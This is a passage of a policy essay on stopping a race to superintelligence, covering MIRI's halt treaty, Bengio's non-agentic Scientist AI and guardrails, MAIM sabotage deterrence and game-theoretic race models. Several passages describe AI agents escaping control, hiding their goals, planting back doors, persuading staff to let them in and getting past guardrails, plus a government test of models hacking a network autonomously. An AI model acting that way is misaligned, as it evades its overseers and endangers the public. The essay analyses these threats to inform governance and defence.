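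Its brevity helps explain how it attracted more than 71,000 signatures from people who agree on little else. The first signatories included Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Some of them might well object to Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The same institute had already asked for a six-month halt to AI training in a 2023 letter, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

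### Costs and objections

The MIRI drafters concede that their plan would mean giving up beneficial AI and the American lead, create openings for authoritarian rule, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should justify a halt.

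That argument somewhat overstates the agreement's benefit, which is the amount by which it lowers the risk. That amount is less than the full 10% if the halt might fail, and the drafters admit that they can't predict how well enforcement would work. Still, even a cut from 10% to 5% would be an enormous gain. The argument is weaker against somebody who thinks that careful developers could reduce the risk by a similar amount while keeping the benefits of AI.

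People are similarly divided over giving up the United States' lead. The drafters see no value in being first to build something uncontrollable. Amodei is more hopeful about alignment, so in his view the United States would give up a real advantage and hand China a veto over future development.

The agreement would require considerable surveillance, with governments tracking chips, monitoring training, interviewing researchers and following where they worked. The drafters reply that the danger of authoritarian rule is greater without the agreement, because an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. But this applies only if somebody aligns a superintelligence, which the drafters think developers are not on course to do. On their own assumptions, the stronger defence is that extinction would be worse than surveillance.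 They also suggest keeping the authorities' powers narrow and under multilateral control.

Other critics ask why the halt must come now or last so long. Some would wait until AI is visibly dangerous. The drafters answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and that a halt is much easier to enforce before somebody has trained a dangerous model than after. Others would pause briefly and have AI systems do the alignment research. The drafters allow that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they doubt it because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may themselves be misaligned. They also note that AI companies have published no detailed plan for this.

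A different complaint is that the agreement is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. This shortens breakout time, the time a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to cheat. A government could start with the data centres it already has, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. The drafters kept the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

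## The view that non-agentic AI makes restraint easier

The MIRI drafters accept that their halt would deny people many of the potential benefits of better AI. Yoshua Bengio thinks people could keep a large part of those benefits by relying on non-agentic AI, and he and his colleagues hope this would make global coordination easier.

Scientist AI, the proposed non-agentic system, might help with the problem of a lone builder by giving states less reason to build agents, screening the actions of agents that somebody builds anyway, and helping everyone else prepare defences.

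### A model that only predicts

Scientist AI would explain data and estimate how likely statements are to be true. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. A doctor might ask how likely a new drug is to harm patients with kidney disease. The system would give a probability and have no goal that depended on whether anybody prescribed the drug.

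Current models learn partly by imitating people and partly from rewards for answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues think both methods can produce unwanted goals. The Scientist AI they propose would learn from a fixed set of data, and its developers would never reward it for the effects of its answers. It would also treat most text as evidence that someone wrote it, not that it is true. Given a diary entry about fearing death, it would try to explain why the person wrote it, whereas a model trained to imitate the writer might pick up the fear.

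In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, training of this kind would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. To cause the harms they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training rewards them. The proof applies to a design rather than a working system, and they list what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve without supplying a finished method for it. The proof also leaves out deliberate misuse and harm from honest mistakes, and someone could still use the predictor inside an agent.

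### What a state gives up by refraining

The case that non-agentic AI can supply the benefits is strongest in science. AI systems that predict protein shapes have already helped biologists without being general agents. Bengio and colleagues describe how the same approach could cover a whole cycle of research. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep several theories that fit the existing data and propose the experiments most likely to tell them apart. People would run the chosen experiments and add the results to the data, and the cycle would repeat.

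A non-agentic alternative only holds back a builder who is unwilling to forgo agents if it is nearly as good as an agent at what the builder wants. That is plausible in drug development, because a trial takes years whether a person or an AI plans it. It is much less plausible for writing software or running an office, where customers are paying for the AI to do the work. Gwern's point about the human checker applies here, since a system that only advises leaves a person to carry out every step.

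The builder must also want something that keeps its value when others have it. A cancer drug is just as valuable to France if Brazil has it too, but military superiority requires that rivals be weaker. If every country has Scientist AI and one country also has agents, that country keeps whatever advantage the agents provide. Bengio and colleagues list military competition among the causes of the race, along with the desire for power and the wish of a few people to see AI replace humanity, and better medicine would not satisfy any of these motives.

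Non-agentic AI would probably have its main effect on states and companies that would otherwise build agents mostly to avoid missing the benefits. If they drop out, there are fewer projects to watch and more governments willing to enforce a rule. Members of an agreement could also run Scientist AI on their own computers and refuse access to holdouts, which would give holdouts a reason to join. That would work only while nobody published or stole the model. A defector who got hold of it would have a strong research assistant and could also turn it into an agent.

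### Bengio on treaties and national interest

Bengio believes states already have enough reason to agree. In an interview Transformer published in early 2026, *Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*, he said an international agreement was in the "rational interest of various countries" because each wants the others to follow rules. He said this had happened with nuclear risks.

Bengio made a broader appeal on September 23, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He told the Council's members that the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of companies' choices, and that it threatens every nation. He asked them to agree that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train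 and to release. A developer who could prove that an agent was safe would presumably get the licence, so this is not a ban on agents as such.

The nuclear comparison is less encouraging than Bengio's interview made it sound. His October essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), recalls the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control. The plan failed within a year, he wrote, "undone by a race that neither side would step out of first". The superpowers later negotiated limits on their weapons, but by then both had large arsenals. Since one dangerous agent may be enough to harm everyone, similar limits on AI could come too late.

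Governments were divided in the week of his speech. Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The week before, President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", AFP reported in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). A government that thinks the danger is invented has no reason to give up agents for its own safety. It might still sign an agreement if it lost very little by doing so, which Scientist AI is supposed to make possible, but a state that sees no benefit in signing would refuse even a small loss.

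Bengio doesn't seem to be counting on governments. In the same essay he doubted that enough regulation would come in time. He also rejected the argument that America must get ahead of China, saying that neither country is ready to build AI safely. He urged researchers who prioritize safety to leave the leading companies, and said that groups like his own lack time and people.

### Screening agents that people build anyway

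Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system consider several reasonable interpretations of a safety rule and estimate the probability that an action breaks at least one of them. The guardrail blocks the action if that probability is above a set threshold.

The 2026 design applies a similar test to the predictor's own answers. It compares the odds of harm when the system answers and when it stays silent. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% if the system stays silent and 5% if it answers. Answering raises the odds about fivefold, from 1:99 to 1:19, and the system withholds its answer if that increase exceeds the threshold.

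*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as a possible guardrail for any agent "regardless of how it was built". The paper is right that the agent's construction doesn't matter, but who runs the agent does, because a guardrail can block only the actions that somebody sends to it. It does nothing about a rogue project that never installs one. An inspector could require one, but then the inspector, not the guardrail, would be finding and restraining the builder.

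Screening could still help with builders who are careless but not hostile. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, any company selling agents has a commercial reason to want a reliable check on them. In the earlier example of twenty actors, a cheap guardrail that cut each one's chance of building a dangerous agent from 5% to 2% would lower the chance of at least one such agent from 64% to about 33%. The remaining risk of disaster would still be high, and it would likely come from the builders least interested in guardrails.

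Screening may also work poorly where people do install it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues from its theorems that a filter in front of a more powerful model cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail must be as intelligent as the agent it oversees. The critics then ask why anyone would run the untrusted agent at all if they had a trustworthy system with similar abilities that probably needed similar computing power.

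One objection is that non-agentic AI only makes predictions, so people who want a job done still need something to do it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the safest agent to start from may be a Scientist AI that developers have turned into an agent and surrounded with guardrails. Owners of existing agents may not want to replace them, however. A filter that misses a few harmful requests is also less reassuring against an intelligent agent looking for the gaps, even if it prevents most accidents. Bengio and colleagues call for more research on agents that hide their goals.

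### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that it had about 40 staff by July 2026. Its immediate goal was a guardrail that could attach to other companies' models. An executive told Patriquin that LawZero might eventually make a new model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude, but it had not settled on a final product.

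Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" of Scientist AI. In September Canada and Germany jointly gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, about US$216 million. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November article *How to keep AI in check?*.

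LawZero therefore has a theoretical argument, money and components in development, but it has not yet demonstrated a product. Its order of work also matters for defection, because it is starting with the guardrail, the use of Scientist AI that an unwilling builder can most easily ignore. States would give up less by forgoing agents only if LawZero or somebody else built a general predictor good enough to compete with the agents that tens of millions of people already use. Such a predictor may come later, but governments deciding in 2026 whether to forgo agents would have to trust that it will.

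### Defence by those who refrain

Defence is the only one of the three uses that doesn't require the defector's cooperation. Bengio argued for it before he founded LawZero. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that no regulation would be perfect, so governments should also pay for research on countermeasures to rogue AI. He wanted several highly secure laboratories to do this work under multilateral oversight, to reduce the risk of an arms race. With several laboratories, the defence also wouldn't depend on one team's success or one government's good behaviour. More recently he has urged Canada to join like-minded democracies in building and regulating AI, according to The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*.

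Such laboratories can protect people only if they anticipate the kind of attack, find a countermeasure and get it into use before the attack comes. Scientist AI could help most with the first two steps. It could predict how a rogue agent would behave, since a model can predict an agent's choices without being an agent itself, and it could look for software weaknesses or vaccine candidates. Governments and companies would still have to put the countermeasures into use.

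Defenders without agents might not be able to keep up with an attacker that has them. The attacker's advantage is clearest in computer security. An agent can try one way in after another at machine speed, while defenders who require human approval have to wait for it at each step. Bengio said in his interview with Transformer that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than people's ability to detect and block its use in attacks. An agent might also bypass technical defences by persuading an employee to let it in.

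Bengio said in September that if capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, it is "almost certain" that some AI systems will be smart enough to get through "our defenses" (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, 2026). He was speaking about defences in general, so if he is right, defenders who have agents are vulnerable too. His forecast is therefore more an argument for preventing dangerous agents than for giving agents to defenders.

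Agents would also save defenders little time in the main example that Bengio and colleagues give, in which a rogue superintelligence secretly prepares a contagious and lethal virus and then releases it. Even with help from friendly superintelligences, people would need months or years to produce a vaccine, because clinical trials and manufacturing may take much longer than finding a candidate. The attacker could release more viruses during that time. Agents would have to wait for the same trials. Stockpiles of protective equipment and spare vaccine factories would save more time, and people can build both without agents.

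Defenders have some advantages of their own. They can start preparing years before an attack, and they can inspect the software they protect, with the owner's permission. If an agreement limits chips, they might also have far more computing power than a hidden attacker. They can automate some responses without a general agent. For example, a simple program can disconnect a computer as soon as a predictor's estimated probability of a break-in crosses some threshold. A ban on highly capable general agents could still allow narrow defensive ones.

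These arguments rest on examples rather than measured contests between the two sides, so any verdict is tentative. Defenders without general agents probably have a reasonable chance against a moderately capable agent with little compute, if they have prepared. Their chances look poor against a superintelligence, which could choose a kind of attack nobody had prepared for. The plan works best if the agreement also keeps the defector small.

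Bengio and colleagues seem to recognize this. They write that treaties can reduce the danger from rogue systems but cannot remove it, and that humanity may therefore need a safe agentic superintelligence for its defence. Scientist AI would help researchers find out whether such a system can be built, and how. They think it would be better suited to this work than an untrusted agent, which might hide a back door in the design. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio described non-agentic AI as the start of a possible path towards safe agents.

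This turns forgoing agents into postponing them. Somebody would still have to solve alignment, though with better tools and perhaps more time. It also creates a problem with rival states, because a laboratory preparing a defensive superintelligence looks, from outside, very much like one trying to dominate the world. Multilateral oversight could reassure China if Chinese inspectors took part, but a network of only like-minded democracies would give China good reason to suspect it was the target.

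## The view that threats can do the work of a treaty

If China saw a group of democracies building a defensive superintelligence, it might sabotage the project without waiting to learn its purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would be tempted to do this, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter governments from starting such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

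### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival will either control the system and perhaps get weapons nobody else can resist, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Promises wouldn't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

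The government also has the means to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A rival would probably start with spying and covert sabotage. If the project went on, the rival could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the builder a chance to back down.

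The name imitates mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower dares to strike first because the other could still strike back. But MAIM relies on preemption rather than retaliation. The rival disables the project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify.

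### Whether states already deter each other

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney separates the original paper's descriptive claim, that states already face this threat by default, from its normative claim, that they should make the threat clearer and more stable. Someone could accept that states will sabotage each other and still think that encouraging them is a terrible idea.

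MAIM's proponents describe it as the existing situation in their paper, but in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* they only "expect it will become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility.

The weaker version fits the public evidence better. Michael Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* finds that neither government seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In August, the think tank CNAS's report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) urged the American government to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing human-level general AI, which suggests that Washington had no settled plan, at least in public. Secret sabotage could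 already be happening, but a threat can't deter a government that doesn't know about it.

Delaney estimates how likely the descriptive claim is to come true, with the United States as the builder and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only America has superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The first two steps alone give a 42% chance of a six-month delay. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can find the logic fairly convincing and still doubt that it will restrain anyone.

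To strengthen MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss what would provoke them, tie threats to especially dangerous activities, and agree on inspections. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for power. Delaney adds that a government committed to MAIM might build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and forgo the highest level of computer security. He writes that whether this is wise depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much alignment would benefit from the extra time, and how one feels about sharing the future with China.

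MAIM would not keep everyone from building agents. China's main reason to attack is the fear of falling far behind, so if it keeps up with the United States, both countries can go on building more capable systems. An agent could still escape human control. A government worried about that would still have a reason to sabotage its rival, but it would also have to stop building agents itself.

### Acting before the violator finishes

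Threats and treaties both have to stop a violator in time. The condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Time to act runs until the action halts the project. Suppose a government secretly decides to break a limit on training, and needs 18 months to build a data centre and train the forbidden model. Its rivals notice the construction after 5 months, spend 4 months checking the evidence and issuing warnings, and take 1 month to disable the site. They stop the project after 10 months, 8 months before the model would have been finished.

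Now suppose the government already has a lawful data centre full of office agents, and switches the chips to automated AI research. It then needs only 12 weeks to reach the forbidden capability. The rivals work much faster than before, noticing after 6 weeks, deciding in 4 and acting in another 4. They still finish two weeks too late. They could succeed by deciding within a week, but that would leave little time to find out whether the alarm was false.

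The second plan fails because the violator already has the chips. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) therefore recommends drawing the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. An earlier line lengthens breakout time and is easier for rivals to monitor, though it would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Gradual escalation also takes time. Each warning or small act of sabotage gives the builder a chance to stop, but also a few more weeks to work. This approach suits the 18-month project, but the 12-week one could be finished before the escalation is enough to stop it.

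The rivals may have to meet the condition more than once. If a strike sets the project back by six months, they have six months to detect the rebuilding, decide what to do and act again.

### What a rival can see

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they can mislead. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models, surprised senior US policymakers in January 2025. A rival could miss a similar advance in algorithms. It could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and start a conflict.

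Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. This is partly right, since frightened governments might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But under MAIM, governments would prepare to attack, so it needs better intelligence than a plan without such preparations.

Getting the inspections is also a problem. The original paper suggests that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to see. The government could threaten other assets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail.

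Hendrycks and Khoja propose that fully autonomous AI research should be one of the activities that provoke sabotage. They distinguish it from today's research, in which AI systems assist people. A company could move from one to the other by what strategists call salami slicing, handing AI systems a little more of the work each month, and its rivals might never find a moment that justified an attack.

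Vague lines can still deter. Delaney notes that nobody has defined what a Russian jet or drone must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja add that early acts of sabotage can show a builder where the limit lies. These replies persuade me that a precise line isn't essential, but the comparison with jets is imperfect, because a pilot usually knows which country's airspace is ahead, while a developer may not know how capable its next model will be until after training it.

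### Whether sabotage would stop the project

A government that fears sabotage can spread its chips over many sites, protect them or move them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this would take much time and money, which the builder could otherwise spend on research, and would warn rivals of its intentions. Their answer is strong for now, because the largest sites are few and conspicuous, but it is weaker if governments take these measures early for other reasons. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody can launch a successful first strike. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, and they say their strategy isn't meant to slow AI down. Such protection might make war less likely, but it would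 also make a reckless builder harder to stop.

Even successful sabotage may only cause delay. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can restore one saved before an attack. Malicious software might damage the chips themselves, but MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both countries but didn't stop them.

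A state that expects to dominate the world might well accept a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop such a state completely, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid attack. A delay is valuable to people who want time to work on alignment, but much less so to people who want nobody ever to build the system.

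### Whether sabotage would start a war

Attacking data centres could lead to war between nuclear powers. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, said in September that American agencies should study what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. He conceded that such strikes could cause full-scale war, according to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, replied that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but his reaction suggests the political pressure it would face.

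Proponents answer that a race to superintelligence could cause a war anyway, and that small, early acts of sabotage leave room to negotiate. Delaney thinks the American public would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage. But a builder can use the fear of war to deter interference by threatening severe retaliation. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If they are right, a threat large enough to stop a determined builder is hard to believe, and the limited sabotage that a country could credibly threaten may not be enough.

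### An AI that is already at work

A nuclear missile can sit in its silo for decades, so a rival has time to build its own missiles and deter an attack. But a developer can use an AI system as soon as it is ready, and may do so internally before anyone outside knows the system exists. Mazarr argues that whichever side reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the other from striking.

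Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is meant to work before then, and that most projections put months to years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, which would leave no time for any decision. Rivals could stop some projects in the months-to-years range but not others, as the invented cases show.

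Superintelligence might also be less decisive than MAIM assumes. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and his co-author Delaney questioned whether one state could get far enough ahead, since China and the United States are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a short lead into an enormous one. Delaney also notes that even superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before a rival launched some of them. If so, being late would be less disastrous for the rival, but it would also have less reason to risk a war by striking. MAIM works best if superintelligence is decisive enough to frighten governments but arrives slowly enough for them to act.

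### Sanctions, and groups too small to strike

Sanctions are less dangerous than sabotage, but they usually work more slowly. If the rivals in the 18-month example imposed trade sanctions instead of disabling the site, and the sanctions took two years to change the violator's mind, the whole response would take 33 months and the violator would finish first. A government that expects to dominate the world, or to be dominated if it stops, may also decide that continuing is worth the lost trade.

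An embargo on chips can work faster because it takes away something the project needs. If the violator still had to import most of its chips, the project could stall without anyone changing their mind. Sanctions are therefore most useful early and against countries that depend on foreign suppliers. If the violator already has the hardware, the remaining response is sabotage.

Threats to attack data centres or cut off trade are not much use against a small group running a downloaded model, because it has no large data centre and little trade. A terrorist group may not care about threats at all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deal with such groups separately, through nonproliferation, which means keeping advanced chips and the most dangerous models out of their hands. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) finds that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not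 contain dangerous abilities permanently, and that controls can weaken even if policy doesn't change. Threats between states could help indirectly, by pressing a government to police the companies and laboratories on its territory.

The MIRI draft treaty allows sanctions and, as a last resort, attacks, so it is not the kind of treaty without force that MAIM's proponents criticize. Both plans need somebody who can detect a violation and is willing to act on it. The treaty would add agreed limits and regular inspections, which would shorten the time needed to detect a violation and decide on a response. It would also make an attack less likely to look like the start of a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves call MAIM's tools "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. Threats might persuade governments to accept inspections, but without inspections, the governments making the threats would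 have to risk war based mostly on what their spies reported.

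## Whether it pays to build agents when others refrain

Governments need threats and inspections only if somebody would gain by building agents while others hold back. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the gain could be very large. But a lone builder risks being destroyed by its own agent, and a rational one would weigh that risk against the gain.

### What agents are worth in 2026

Several companies sell agents, so nobody is a lone builder yet and today's figures are only a rough guide.

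Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026). This revenue came from all its products, not just agents, and was less than its operating expenses of about $17 billion. In the third quarter, revenue was $16.8 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this growth disappointing and partly blamed strong competition from OpenAI. If OpenAI had given up agents, Anthropic would presumably have kept more customers, so a company can gain more from building agents when others refrain.

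These figures are a better guide to the cost of a rollback than to the gain from breaking a cap. Under a cap, everyone could keep selling today's agents, so a violator would gain only from whatever its new agents did better.

Existing contracts also make restraint expensive. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes seven agreements for computing capacity and equipment that total $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that, so it would owe about $441 billion even if it stopped building. A cap would also hurt less than a rollback, since Anthropic could use the capacity to run existing models.

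An advantage in research may matter more than an advantage in sales, because agents that help build better agents could widen a lead. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by the same month, agents that staff used interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

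Progress has probably not sped up by anything like that ratio. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. But a lone builder willing to read less could go faster, as Gwern argues about the human checker. Mowshowitz says Anthropic claims in its filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

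For a state, the clearest gain is in hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The quickest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

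The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real target would be harder to attack. Still, if only one state had such agents, it could attack a great many networks for the price of one team of human hackers. Its advantage would shrink as others improved their defences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organizations to reassess theirs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

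### A game between two states

A simple game shows how the gain and the danger combine. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Two states each decide whether to build highly capable agents. If both refrain, each gets a payoff of 1. If either builds and no agent escapes control, the winner gets 3 and the loser gets L. If an agent escapes, both get −10. When both build, each is equally likely to win, but an agent is more likely to escape because both are rushing.

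Suppose L is 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% with one builder and 20% with two. A lone builder has a 90% chance of getting 3 and a 10% chance of getting −10, for an average of 1.7. The state that refrains has a 90% chance of getting 0 and the same 10% chance of −10, for an average of −1. If both build, each has a 40% chance of winning, a 40% chance of losing and a 20% chance of catastrophe, for an average of −0.8.

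The table compares these payoffs with those for higher risks, 20% with one builder and 30% with two. The letters are standard in game theory.

| Outcome for one state | Letter | Risks of 10% and 20% | Risks of 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain (reward) | R | 1 | 1 |
| It builds and the other refrains (temptation) | T | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Both build (punishment) | P | −0.8 | −1.95 |
| It refrains and the other builds (sucker's payoff) | S | −1 | −2 |

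At the lower risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by building whether the other refrains (1.7 instead of 1) or builds (−0.8 instead of −1). Both therefore build and get −0.8, though each would get 1 if both refrained. Trust doesn't help, because a state certain that the other will refrain still gains by building. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties that reduce a lone builder's payoff by more than 0.7 on average.

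At the higher risks, a state that expects the other to refrain does better by refraining too (1 rather than 0.4). If it expects the other to build, it does very slightly better by building. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Both states want the agreement and neither wants to cheat on it, but each has to believe that the other will comply before it has reason to refrain.

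With these payoffs, the temptation disappears once a lone builder's risk of catastrophe passes 2 in 13, or about 15%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model in which mutual restraint has a payoff of zero. In that model, the temptation disappears when the risk exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from catastrophe. The threshold is 50% if the loss is as large as the value of winning, and 10% if it is nine times as large.

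The essay responds to Hunter Ash, who argued that an agreement makes no sense unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure is about right for someone who thinks extinction is only as bad as victory is good, but few governments would say they value victory that highly.

### How much confidence a state needs

In an assurance game, a state can work out how sure it has to be. Let c be the probability that the other state refrains. Refraining gives an average payoff of cR + (1 − c)S, and building gives cT + (1 − c)P. Refraining is better when

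c(R − T) > (1 − c)(P − S)

The left side is what a state gains by refraining alongside a partner who refrains, weighted by how likely that is. The right side is what it loses by refraining while the other builds. Solving for c gives the confidence needed:

c > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

At the higher risks with L = 0, R − T is 0.6 and P − S is 0.05, so the state needs only about 8% confidence. It has little to lose from misplaced trust, because building a second dangerous agent would hardly help it.

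The answer changes quickly if losing the race is worse than 0.

| Payoff from losing (L) | Refrain alone (S) | Both build (P) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1.95 | 8% |
| −1 | −2.8 | −2.3 | 45% |
| −5 | −6 | −3.7 | 79% |

L doesn't affect R or T, so the fear of losing gives a state no reason to cheat on a partner it fully trusts. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this point to reassure people who worry about losing to China. But L strongly affects how much trust the state needs. If losing means lower exports, a government could accept an agreement with a fairly high risk of cheating. If it means living at a rival's mercy, a one-in-four chance that the rival is cheating is enough to make building the better choice.

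### What a substitute for agents does

Supporters of non-agentic AI hope it will raise R, the payoff from mutual restraint. Suppose it raises R from 1 to 2 by supplying much of the medicine and science that people wanted from agents. In the first game, with risks of 10% and 20% and L = 0, the payoff from building alone is still 1.7, which is now less than R. The prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes an assurance game, in which each state does better to refrain if it is at least 40% confident that the other will.

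The loser of a race might also benefit from the substitute. If L rises from 0 to 1, a state gets −0.1 by refraining alone and −0.4 by building alongside the other. Refraining is then better whatever the other state does, so the agreement doesn't depend on trust.

These results depend on the substitute replacing what agents offer. If it instead adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including the winner's, then winning is worth 4 and building alone averages 2.6. The prisoner's dilemma returns, because the builder has both the substitute and the agents. If non-agentic AI has already found a cancer treatment, finding one is no longer a reason to build an agent, but faster hacking still is. If losing means military domination, with L at −5, a state needs 90% confidence even when the substitute raises R to 2 and adds nothing to the prize for winning.

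### What the race models found

Researchers have built more detailed models of the same choice, including an early one in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In it, competing developers each decide how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows them down. Its main finding, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), is that competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make them skimp more. Having more competitors also makes the problem worse.

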